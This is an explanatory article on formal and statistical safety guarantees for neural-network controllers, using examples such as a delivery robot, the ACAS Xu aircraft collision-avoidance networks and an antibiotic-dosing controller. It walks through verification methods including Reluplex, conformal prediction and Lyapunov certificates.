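# Formal and statistical safety guarantees for learned neural controllers

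## What a safety guarantee for a learned controller says

A learned neural controller is a trained neural network whose output directly determines the action or plan of a physical system such as a drone, a warehouse robot or a spacecraft. Engineers usually produce one by reinforcement learning, in which a program runs the system many times, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Others train the network to imitate recorded runs. Neither method yields a list of rules that a person could read and check. A safety guarantee is a proven mathematical statement that limits how the system can fail under such a controller. Some guarantees cover every state in a region, while others bound a probability, an average or a long-run rate, and engineers use the word "safe" for all of them.

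For many uses of neural networks, it is hard even to define correct behaviour. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an image classifier, which would hardly be needed if someone could state mathematically which pictures show a dog. Correct behaviour is easier to define for controllers, because a designer can usually name the states that must not occur. The difficulty with controllers is that each action changes the network's next input.

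### The closed loop

Write x(t) for the state of the system at step t, π for the controller and f for the physics that turns a state and an action into the next state. Controller and system together form the closed loop:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Suppose a delivery robot drives straight towards a wall and must not hit it. Let x be its distance from the wall in metres and let each action u be a step forward, so that f(x, u) = x − u. The failure set, the states the system must never enter, is x ≤ 0. Suppose the network computes π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x − 1), which takes a single neuron. Each step then halves the robot's distance to a point one metre short of the wall. If it starts between 2 and 4 metres from the wall, it is between 1.5 and 2.5 metres away after one step and between 1.25 and 1.75 after two. These intervals are reachable sets, which contain all the states the closed loop can reach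 from the given starting states. The robot is safe up to a time horizon T if no reachable set up to step T overlaps the failure set.

The reachable set is easy to compute exactly for a controller with one neuron, but this is usually infeasible with thousands. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical substitute, which is to compute at each step a box that certainly contains every possible next state. Such a box is a sound enclosure, but it can be loose. The crudest way to get one for the robot is to bound x and π(x) separately. For x between 2 and 4, the step lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the box for the next distance runs from 0.5 to 3.5, though the real range is only 1.5 to 2.5. Repeating the calculation gives a second box from −0.75 to 3.5, which includes positions beyond the wall, so the method fails to prove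 that the robot is safe even though it is. Splitting the starting interval in half and bounding each half separately shrinks the first box to between 1 and 3. Li and colleagues' verifier combines such splitting with linear bounds, which account for both terms depending on the same x.

### Why clean test runs are not enough

Now suppose the network has a flaw that makes it output a step of 4 metres when the wall is between 3.00 and 3.01 metres away, while the formula above still holds everywhere else. If the robot starts at a random distance between 2 and 4 metres, it starts inside this window in 0.5% of runs and crashes at once. From any other start, it is within 2.5 metres of the wall after one step and never enters the window. A tester who makes a hundred random runs has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of seeing no crash.

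Real controllers behave much like this. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies to steer a particle past obstacles and kept the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but for each one a verifier found inputs on which the policy drives into a wall. A second measurement of the same policies gave collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are rates per run, each policy was more likely than not to complete 100 trials without a collision, with a probability of about 81% for the best and 54% for the worst.

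In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with seven laser distance sensors and three possible moves, and kept 780 that had succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. They then used a verifier to check whether any sensor reading could make each controller output "forward" when an obstacle blocked the way ahead and a turn would avoid it. Such a reading exists for 752 of the 780. After they added three queries about endless turning on the spot, only two controllers passed every query. A search that follows gradients towards bad inputs needs less computation, but it found only 1,421 collision cases where the verifier found 2,126, and it can never show that no bad input exists.

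Each collision query, however, checks only a single call of the network, so it may find a sensor reading that triggers a crash but never arises in the building where the robot works. Amir and colleagues answer that a robot without a map can meet any arrangement of obstacles. This argument is reasonable for unknown terrain but less convincing for a robot that will only work in one warehouse, where the question is which readings the closed loop can reach.

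### Five promises about one robot

An engineer can give at least five different safety guarantees for the delivery robot, two of which involve data. Calibration data are runs or predictions set aside from training and used only to measure how wrong a model is.

| Promise | Statement |
|---|---|
| Proof over a region | For every start in the region and every t up to T, x(t) is outside the failure set |
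| Failure-probability bound | For a random start, the probability of entering the failure set by step T is at most δ |
| Failure-probability bound with confidence | With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration data, the bound δ is true |
| Expected-cost limit | The average total cost per episode is at most b |
| Long-run error rate | The share of bad steps settles at or below α as the robot keeps running |

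The user sets the risk thresholds δ, b and α, which are the largest acceptable failure probability, expected cost and error rate, respectively. They are in different units, so one cannot replace another.

The flawed robot violates the first guarantee but satisfies the other four. No proof can establish safety over the whole region from 2 to 4 metres, because the failure window lies inside it. The robot's failure probability is 0.5%, so a bound of δ = 1% holds. A confidence of 1 − β means that the analyst has at most a β chance of drawing misleading calibration runs and announcing a false bound. Even when the 1% bound is true, a robot that starts at 3.005 metres still hits the wall.

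If each crash has a cost of 1, the expected cost per episode is 0.005, which is below a limit of b = 0.01. Here the expected cost equals the failure probability. With other costs, the average can hide large differences between runs. Ninety-nine runs with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100 have the same mean as a hundred runs with a cost of 1 each. The appendix to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint limits the expected accumulated cost and does not ensure that each run stays under the limit. The paper's safety theorem does include a high-probability guarantee, but the probability is over the randomness of learning, and the guarantee is that every policy selected during training has an expected cost within the limit.

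For the long-run rate, suppose the robot makes repeated deliveries of twenty steps each, and someone sets it upright after each crash. It crashes about once in 200 deliveries, so roughly one step in 4,000 is bad, far below α = 1%. This guarantee is weak because a single crash in an endless run would not change the long-run rate at all, and at ten decisions a second, a 1% rate permits 360 bad steps an hour. People accept it because online rules can enforce the rate by becoming more cautious after each error, with very little knowledge of the environment.

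The proof over a region is not always the best of the five, because it covers only f. If the flaw is repaired, so that the original formula holds everywhere, but the robot is fitted with a distance sensor that reads 1.5 metres too long, the robot hits the wall within four steps from any start in the region. The theorem is still true of f, but f no longer describes the robot. A failure probability measured on the physical robot would have included the effect of the bad sensor, but it holds only for the starts that the tester sampled. If the loading dock is moved so that every run of the flawed robot begins at 3.005 metres, the failure probability rises from 0.5% to 100%. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the data were gathered and those in which the controller runs.

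The time horizon of a guarantee matters as much as its threshold. A failure chance of one in a thousand per step, independent from step to step, grows to 63% over a thousand steps, so a low failure probability over a short run does not imply a low one over a long run. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses sampled data to bound, with stated confidence, the chance that the system reaches a target set within finite time while avoiding failure. For the delivery robot, the target might be a parking bay. The target set is invariant, meaning that the system stays in it after arrival, so the risk stops accumulating and the finite-time bound holds for all time.

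### The split conformal rule

Much of the statistical work on these guarantees uses split conformal prediction, a method that turns the errors on calibration data into a bound that holds for a new case with a chosen probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the theory, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to robots and other controlled systems.

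Give each calibration run a score, a number that is large when the run went badly. For a robot that follows planned paths, the score could be the greatest distance in metres between the plan and the path it actually drove. With n scores and an error level α, compute

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

and let q be the k-th smallest score. A new run's score is then at most q with probability at least 1 − α. If k comes out larger than n, there are too few data and q is infinite.

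The proof assumes only that the n calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Scores from independent runs under identical conditions are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores, so it is one of the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. It is one of the k smallest exactly when fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, which happens exactly when it is at most q, the kth smallest calibration score. The new score is therefore at most q with probability at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise that probability.

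For n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so q is the 95th smallest score, which is the fifth largest. If q is 0.30 metres, a new run strays further than 0.30 metres from its plan with probability at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the model behind the plan is poor, but a poor model produces large scores and therefore a large q. The rule needs enough data for the level of risk. Lindemann and colleagues give the minimum as n ≥ (1 − α)/α, which is 19 runs for 5%, 999 for 0.1% and just under a million for one in a million.

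An example from the same authors shows how a controller can use q. A simulated robot has to pass within 0.6 units of two places, which it locates only through noisy sensors, and has to reach both with probability 95%. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors. The planner aims to pass within 0.6 − q of the sensed positions, so by the triangle inequality the robot passes within 0.6 of the true positions whenever both sensor errors are at most q. Over 500 repetitions with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, the bound on the sensor error held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases.

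These percentages average over fresh calibration sets as well as fresh test cases. For one fixed set of 99 scores, the true coverage varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and the bound with confidence accounts for that variation. Exchangeability is the more serious concern once a controller is involved. In the example, the sensor errors do not depend on where the robot drives, so the planner can use q freely. Tracking errors do depend on the path. If a designer widens the margins by q, the robot takes new paths, where its tracking errors may follow a different distribution that the old scores no longer bound.

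### Constraints, Transformers and filters

A chance constraint requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. Designers add one to an optimisation problem and look for the lowest-cost controller that meets it, which tends to be only as safe as the constraint requires. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6 at the least actuation cost. Under the standard formulation, the robot abandons some deliveries to save energy and takes a long, safe route on the rest. The same thing happens in a toy problem with two actions, where one has zero cost and is always unsafe, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the constraint requires 25% safety, the optimal controller chooses each action half the time, although always choosing the second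 would give 50% safety. Schmid and colleagues count only the cost of safe runs, so the controller can no longer lower its cost by failing on purpose. In their simulation, this reduced the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7.

A constrained Markov decision process puts the limit on an average instead. The designer models the system as a process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost is at most b. This approach is popular largely because it is convenient. As Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, the problem becomes a linear program when the transition probabilities are known, whereas a chance constraint on the total cost depends on the whole run and generally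 makes the set of acceptable policies nonconvex. They handle the chance constraint by adding the unspent cost budget to the state, so that the probability of overspending obeys a step-by-step recursion.

A Transformer, the type of network behind language models, can act as a controller or route planner by extending a sequence. Its input is a list of vectors that represent, for example, a robot's past states and actions, or the customers on a map and the stops chosen so far. In each layer, attention replaces every vector with a mixture of the vectors it is allowed to use, weighted by how well they match, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. From the final vectors, the network computes either the next action or a score for each possible next stop. The softmax function turns scores x₁, …, xₙ into probabilities by dividing each exp(xᵢ) by the sum of all n exponentials. The program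 picks a stop, appends it to the list and runs the network again, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later choice. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a program that samples from these probabilities will eventually pick a forbidden stop unless other code removes that stop from the options first.

A safety filter checks every action the controller proposes and replaces it with a safer one when needed. Many filters compute a safety score for the current state and override the controller when the score falls below a switching threshold, which is a setting of the filter and distinct from a risk threshold. Corsi and colleagues used a shield, a filter that software builds from a logical specification such as "never collide". The shield reduced collisions to zero for all five of their policies while overriding between 5.3% and 11.0% of actions. It also made each policy 31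 to 40 times slower to run, because it checked every action, including the great majority that needed no correction. To reduce this slowdown, they used a verifier beforehand to find regions of the input space where the network alone is provably safe, and switched the shield on only outside those regions.

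## Aircraft collision avoidance: from checking the network to proving the flight safe

Much of the research on verifying neural networks grew out of ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It tells an aircraft (the ownship) whether to turn when another (the intruder) comes near. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, solved it offline and stored the solution in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table needs over 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table, first a single network and then 45 small ones that together need less than 3 megabytes.

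Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The system picks one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). That network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second. Each network has 300 ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z).

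### Checking the networks with Reluplex

Reluplex is a solver that searches for an input that breaks a given property. If it can show that there is none, the property holds for every input in the region being checked. The property is a set of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs, and everything inside the network is also linear except the ReLU units. Reluplex represents each unit with two variables, b for the sum that enters and f for the value that leaves, and the constraint f = max(0, b). This constraint splits into two linear cases: b ≥ 0 and f = b (the unit is active), or b ≤ 0 and f = 0 (inactive). Once the solver has fixed a case for every unit, the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs, can check whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of cases, about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues show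 that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

Reluplex puts off splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. Suppose a network has one input x, two ReLU units with inputs b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and outputs f₁ and f₂, and a final output y = f₁ + f₂, which is the absolute value of x. To check whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y of at least 0.5, the solver starts with every variable at zero and repairs one violation at a time. It raises y to 0.5, then f₁ to match y, then b₁ to match f₁, then x to match b₁, and finally lowers b₂ to −0.5. Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found an answer, x = 0.5, without splitting into cases.

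Now suppose x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, and the query is again whether y ≥ 0.5 is possible. Bounding the two units separately allows each to reach 0.4 and y to reach 0.8, which doesn't rule out y ≥ 0.5, so the solver splits on the first unit. If that unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit is inactive and y is at most 0.4. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so only the second unit contributes and y is again at most 0.4. Both cases contradict y ≥ 0.5, so no such input exists. Splitting on one unit also fixed the state of the other. Similarly, in the larger aircraft networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often fixed all the others.

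Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
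| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
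| Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The 35 refutations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The refutation after "weak left" was a real fault. It confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the table already seen in simulation, and the plan was to retrain the network.

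General-purpose solvers did far worse than Reluplex. On eight easier queries with a four-hour limit, the best of them answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The method is sound in theory, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It checks its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and repairs its equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Researchers still build on the method, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, though many newer verifiers rely on bound propagation and branch-and-bound.

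### Good advice that comes too late

The third property in the table concerns head-on encounters. It is true of all 42 networks, but it does not protect the aircraft, because it applies only when they are too close for a turn to separate them. The intruder must be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost dead ahead, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second, and in that time even a strong turn moves the ownship less than 30 feet sideways. The standard failure set here is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. If they are at the same altitude, this will happen whatever the network advises.

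It is still a reasonable check on whether the networks learned the table. But it covers only one call of one network. Keeping two aircraft apart depends on the closed loop, which includes a minute or more of advisories, the ownship's motion under each of them, and the system's switches between networks.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove the closed loop safe under favorable assumptions. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship has perfect sensors and follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

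Their method has two ingredients. The first is to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The networks then receive only finitely many inputs, and the verifier can simply run them on each one, with no need to reason about ReLU units. The second is to start from the failure set and work backwards:

1. Divide the failure set into small cells. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, this gives 1,267,200 cells, counting the possible previous advisories and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude.
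2. For each cell, compute exactly which states lead into it one second later. This is possible because the motion under a fixed turn command is linear over that second.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where a network really issues the required command.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which clears the cell, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which gives a complete flight from a legitimate start to a collision.
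5. Replay that flight on the original networks without rounding. If it turns out to be safe, halve the grid steps and try again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurs without rounding. In one case, an ownship flying at 140 feet per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but 56 seconds later the two are 309 feet apart. The ownship is too slow to avoid the intruder, and Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might fix this.

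Another case is harder to excuse because the system causes the near collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, and the ownship, flying at 114 feet per second, has already cleared its path. The starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would pass about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship flew straight on. Instead, the system tells the ownship to turn right, keeps it turning for most of a minute and brings it within 254 feet of the intruder. Simulation studies usually score a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces the total number of near collisions, so a system can score well while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened.

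Random testing finds some of these failures but misses more unusual ones. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 failures per batch. The slowest intruder in any of these failures flew at 928 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. In that flight, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the intruder's relative angle passes from −180 to +180 degrees. This tiny change in position moves the network's input from one end of its range to the other.

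Bak and Tran did get one proof, for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Their program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no collision. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so an operator relying on it would have to fly with the rounding installed, which Bak and Tran think could be attractive for certification. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, so it could miss one. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot failure zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

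The refutation is much more reliable than the proof because anyone can replay the flights. But it applies to an early prototype, and Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so it is unclear how many of these faults came from compressing the table and how many were already in it.

### VerSAILLE: borrowing a proof that already exists

Control theorists have proved by hand that many simple control strategies, none involving a neural network, are safe for unlimited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses those proofs. Its method, VerSAILLE, relies on the existing proof for the physics and checks only that every action the network takes is one the proof allows.

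Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. A typical safety statement has the form

start → [(control; physics)*] safe

In words, if the start condition holds, then the system is safe after any number of rounds of control followed by physics. The asterisk means "any number", so the guarantee has no time limit.

**The envelope.** The control part of the proved statement is a control envelope, a list of every action that is permitted in each state. In one of the paper's examples, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the speed at which it closes and B the strongest braking. Full braking is always permitted. Other accelerations are permitted only if, when the controller next acts, the car can still brake in time. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and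 that every permitted round preserves:

p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp

Suppose B = 100, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and the gap is closing at 40. The car then needs a gap of 40²/200 = 8 to brake. If the gap is 13, coasting for one step reduces it to 9, which is enough, so coasting is permitted. If the gap is 11, coasting would reduce it to 7, so the car has to brake now.

The ModelPlex tool turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the chosen action. The network has to satisfy this formula in every state where the invariant holds. Other states do not matter, because the system never reaches them.

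A verifier searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's action breaks the formula. Like the queries Reluplex answers, this search concerns a single call of the network. But the formula contains terms such as v², and standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curved constraints between linear pieces and run an ordinary verifier on the result. Any violation it reports may be an artefact of the approximation, so they test it against the original formula. This test is manageable because the network is a single linear function in any small region where each ReLU unit stays either active or inactive.

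If the search finds nothing, the envelope permits the network's first action, so the invariant still holds after the first round. The same reasoning applies to every later round. Every run under the network is therefore also a run under the envelope, so the existing proof covers it.

A car-following network with 256 ReLU units failed the check on about 3% of its inputs, and some of those led to crashes. After two rounds of extra training focused on the failing regions, the network passed everywhere except at very small gaps, where an emergency brake can take over. That check took 124 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that compute reachable sets forward in time. On 0.009% of the same states, only one tool could prove anything. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second.

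The aircraft analysis used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for advisories to climb or descend. The networks are related to those of ACAS Xu and have 270 ReLU units each, and the system again selects one according to the previous advisory. With an intruder in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, in 21 and 17 minutes respectively. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the ownship has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network then tells it to descend at the same rate, and a near collision occurs six seconds later.

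Two of the eight networks passed, but that does not make the system safe, because a changed advisory can switch control to one of the six that failed. The two passes also do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, and both networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending. Still, the method lists the regions where a network fails, and the car example shows that a designer can train a network on such a list.

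### Antibiotic doses with the same division of labour

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem in the same way for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every twelve hours the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses a dose. The paper aims to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the patient gets.

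In their model, the drug concentration from a dose D rises to a peak and then decays. The peak equals D times a constant that depends on how fast the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug and on the volume it spreads through. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak stays within the limit. This condition is linear in the dose, so Marabou, an ordinary network verifier, can check it. Safety across successive doses then follows by induction. The doses are spaced so that each peaks before the next is given, which means the concentration from earlier doses is already falling when the new dose is added.

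Rocq, a proof assistant that mechanically checks each step of a proof, confirms that the condition on the network implies the limit for any number of doses. A language called Vehicle translates one specification into both a query for Marabou and an assumption for Rocq. Marabou's result is assumed rather than checked, because Marabou supplies no certificate that Rocq could check. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in Marabou or in the translation could therefore invalidate the whole result.

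A machine-checked theorem can also differ from what readers take it to mean. This one allows the patient to start with some of the drug already in the blood, but its formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the controller has given. The starting amount affects the first dose and is then left out of the calculation. Much the same argument may well show that a controller that measures the real concentration is safe, but that would require a separate theorem. The result also does not show whether the treatment works. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate the network's dosing, and a network that gave almost none of the drug would still satisfy the theorem.

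### If the model or the sensors are wrong

Like the delivery robot with the faulty distance sensor, these systems can fail even though their proofs still hold for the equations. A modest error in the model is enough to break the safety limit. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 80 where the model assumes 100. If the car starts braking at a gap of 8 while closing at 40, which the proof allows, it hits the car in front at a relative speed of about 18. For the antibiotic, suppose the patient absorbs the drug at a rate of 1 per hour and the model assumes elimination at 0.1 per hour. If failing kidneys halve the elimination rate, the largest first dose the proof allows takes the concentration about 10% over the limit.

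Wrong assumptions weaken a refutation of safety less than they weaken a proof. The collisions Bak and Tran found happen with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight, and a real encounter could look like that. A safety proof under the same assumptions would give an operator little assurance about an intruder that turns.

One remedy is to model the uncertainty and prove safety against all of it. Teuber and colleagues did this for an airship steering around obstacles in gusty wind, using an envelope that has to hold for every wind within set limits. The network had flown 30,000 test steps without a crash, but the verifier found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of its input space. Testing had missed the dangerous sequences of gusts because they were so rare in the simulator. A designer who considers the worst-case wind too strict an assumption can instead use certificates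 for random systems, which bound the probability of failure.

Sensor errors can be modelled in the same way, though this is difficult for cameras because a slight change of angle can alter every pixel. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat the image as a set of objects that move and rotate with the state of the system. For a range of states, they compute linear bounds on each pixel, then pass these through the controller and the physics to enclose all the states the system could reach next. They tested the method on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The bounds hold only if the real camera produces the kind of image that the model describes, and the analysis covers movement but not changes in brightness.

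Monitors generated by ModelPlex can also detect a wrong model during operation, by comparing the physical system's behaviour with the equations in the proof. They raise an alarm only after the system has departed from its model, so they help only if there is still enough distance to brake or turn.

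## Stabilising controllers proved with a neural network verifier

VerSAILLE needs a hand-written safety proof for the physics, and for most machines nobody has written one. A designer can instead train a certificate along with the controller. A certificate is a function of the state with properties that, once checked, imply that the closed loop is safe or stable. For a controller that should bring a machine to rest, the usual choice is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like the energy left in the machine. If every step removes at least a fixed fraction of it, the machine has to settle, so a check of one step of the closed loop gives a guarantee with no time limit.

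### The Lyapunov conditions

Write g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for one step of the closed loop and x* for the resting state. Li and colleagues give conditions on a function V and a set S of states around x*:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in S.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
- Whenever x is in S, g(x) is in S too.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value. With κ = 0.1, V falls to at most about 0.5% of its starting value after fifty steps. If S does not overlap the failure set, the machine also stays safe for ever.

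The verifier, α,β-CROWN, works on boxes of states. From a state near the corner of a box, the next state can have a lower V but lie outside the box, where nothing has been checked. To ensure that the state stays in S, Li and colleagues pick a box B and a level ρ, and let S be the part of B where V is below ρ. For every x in B, the verifier must show either that V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside S, or that V drops by the required fraction and g(x) is in B. From any state in S, the next state is then in B with a lower V, so it is also in S, and the same holds at every later step.

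In continuous time the condition limits the rate of change of V, and Li and colleagues exclude a small neighbourhood of x*. Their theorem then guarantees that the machine enters this neighbourhood in finite time and stays there, which is slightly weaker than converging to x*. If the machine never has to come to rest, a barrier function can replace V. The barrier function is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and it must never fall fast enough to cross zero.

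### Bounding the whole loop at once

Suppose the delivery robot has to park at a charging point at x = 0, which it can approach from either side. A network with two ReLU units drives it, and one step of the closed loop is

x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

Only one unit is active at a time, and each step halves the distance, so x⁺ = 0.5x. Take V(x) = |x|, which is the small network from the Reluplex example. With κ = 0.1, the robot passes if

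F(x) = V(x⁺) − 0.9·V(x)

is never positive. F contains the controller, the physics and the certificate. The verifier treats it as a single computation graph, a chain of simple operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs, and needs to determine only its sign over the box.

For x between 0.5 and 1, interval arithmetic, the crude method from the wall example, puts −0.5·ReLU(x) between −0.5 and −0.25 and ReLU(−x) at zero. This gives a range of 0 to 0.75 for x⁺, but the true range is 0.25 to 0.5. With the loose range, V(x⁺) could be as high as 0.75 and 0.9·V(x) as low as 0.45, so F could be as high as 0.3 and the check fails.

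Linear bound propagation propagates formulas in x through the graph instead of numbers. On this interval, ReLU(x) is exactly x and ReLU(−x) is exactly 0, so the formula for x⁺ simplifies to 0.5x, which gives the true range. F becomes −0.4x, which is at most −0.2, so the check succeeds.

On the full interval from −1 to 1, each unit can be on or off. For an input z in that range, ReLU(z) lies below the line 0.5z + 0.5, which joins its two end points, and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. To bound x⁺ from above, the verifier replaces a unit with a positive weight by its upper line and a unit with a negative weight by its lower line:

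x⁺ ≤ x − 0.5·αx + 0.5·(−0.5x + 0.5) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25

With α = 0, the upper bound on x⁺ is 1, twice the true maximum of 0.5. With α = 1, the bound is exactly 0.5. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to a gradient search for good slopes like this. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient during training. The same procedure handles any operation with known linear bounds, including softmax, although attention needs more than that.

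### Splitting the box

Even with good slopes, the best upper bound on F these rules can give over the whole interval from −1 to 1 is 0.5, because they bound V(x⁺) and V(x) separately and both have a kink at zero. If the verifier splits the interval at 0, every unit has a fixed state on each half. F is then −0.4x on the right half and 0.4x on the left, so it is never positive.

The verifier uses branch-and-bound. It computes a bound for a box, discards the box if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half. Li and colleagues' program can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can split a box along its longest side, but it usually does better by splitting the side with the largest product of width and slope in the linear bound, because that variable contributes most to the slack. It can also split on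 the state of a ReLU unit, as Reluplex does. The "β" in the name refers to the multipliers that incorporate such a split into the bounds.

The verifier first follows gradients to search for a counterexample, because a single state that violates the property disproves it. A run can end with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. A timeout leaves the property neither proved nor disproved.

At x = 0 the robot's F is exactly zero, and the program accepts only strict inequalities, so Li and colleagues' example code checks F < 10⁻⁶ instead. V can therefore rise by up to 10⁻⁶ near the resting state, and with κ = 0.1 the argument shows only that V ends up at or below 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. This makes no practical difference for a robot at rest, but the tolerance belongs in the statement of the result.

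### Training the controller and its certificate together

Hardly any network passes such a check after ordinary training. One remedy is to feed the counterexamples back into training. Suppose the robot's controller starts with weights of 2.5 where the good controller has 0.5. Then x⁺ = −1.5x, the robot overshoots further at every step, and F(x) = 0.6|x|. The search finds the worst violation at x = 1. Lowering the weights by 0.7 gives x⁺ = −0.8x and F(x) = −0.1|x|, and the verifier can now prove the property. In a real problem the same updates also change V, which matters because distance alone is often a bad measure of energy. A drone moving quickly away from its target gets further away before it can turn round, so V has to combine speed and position, and the right weighting isn't known in advance.

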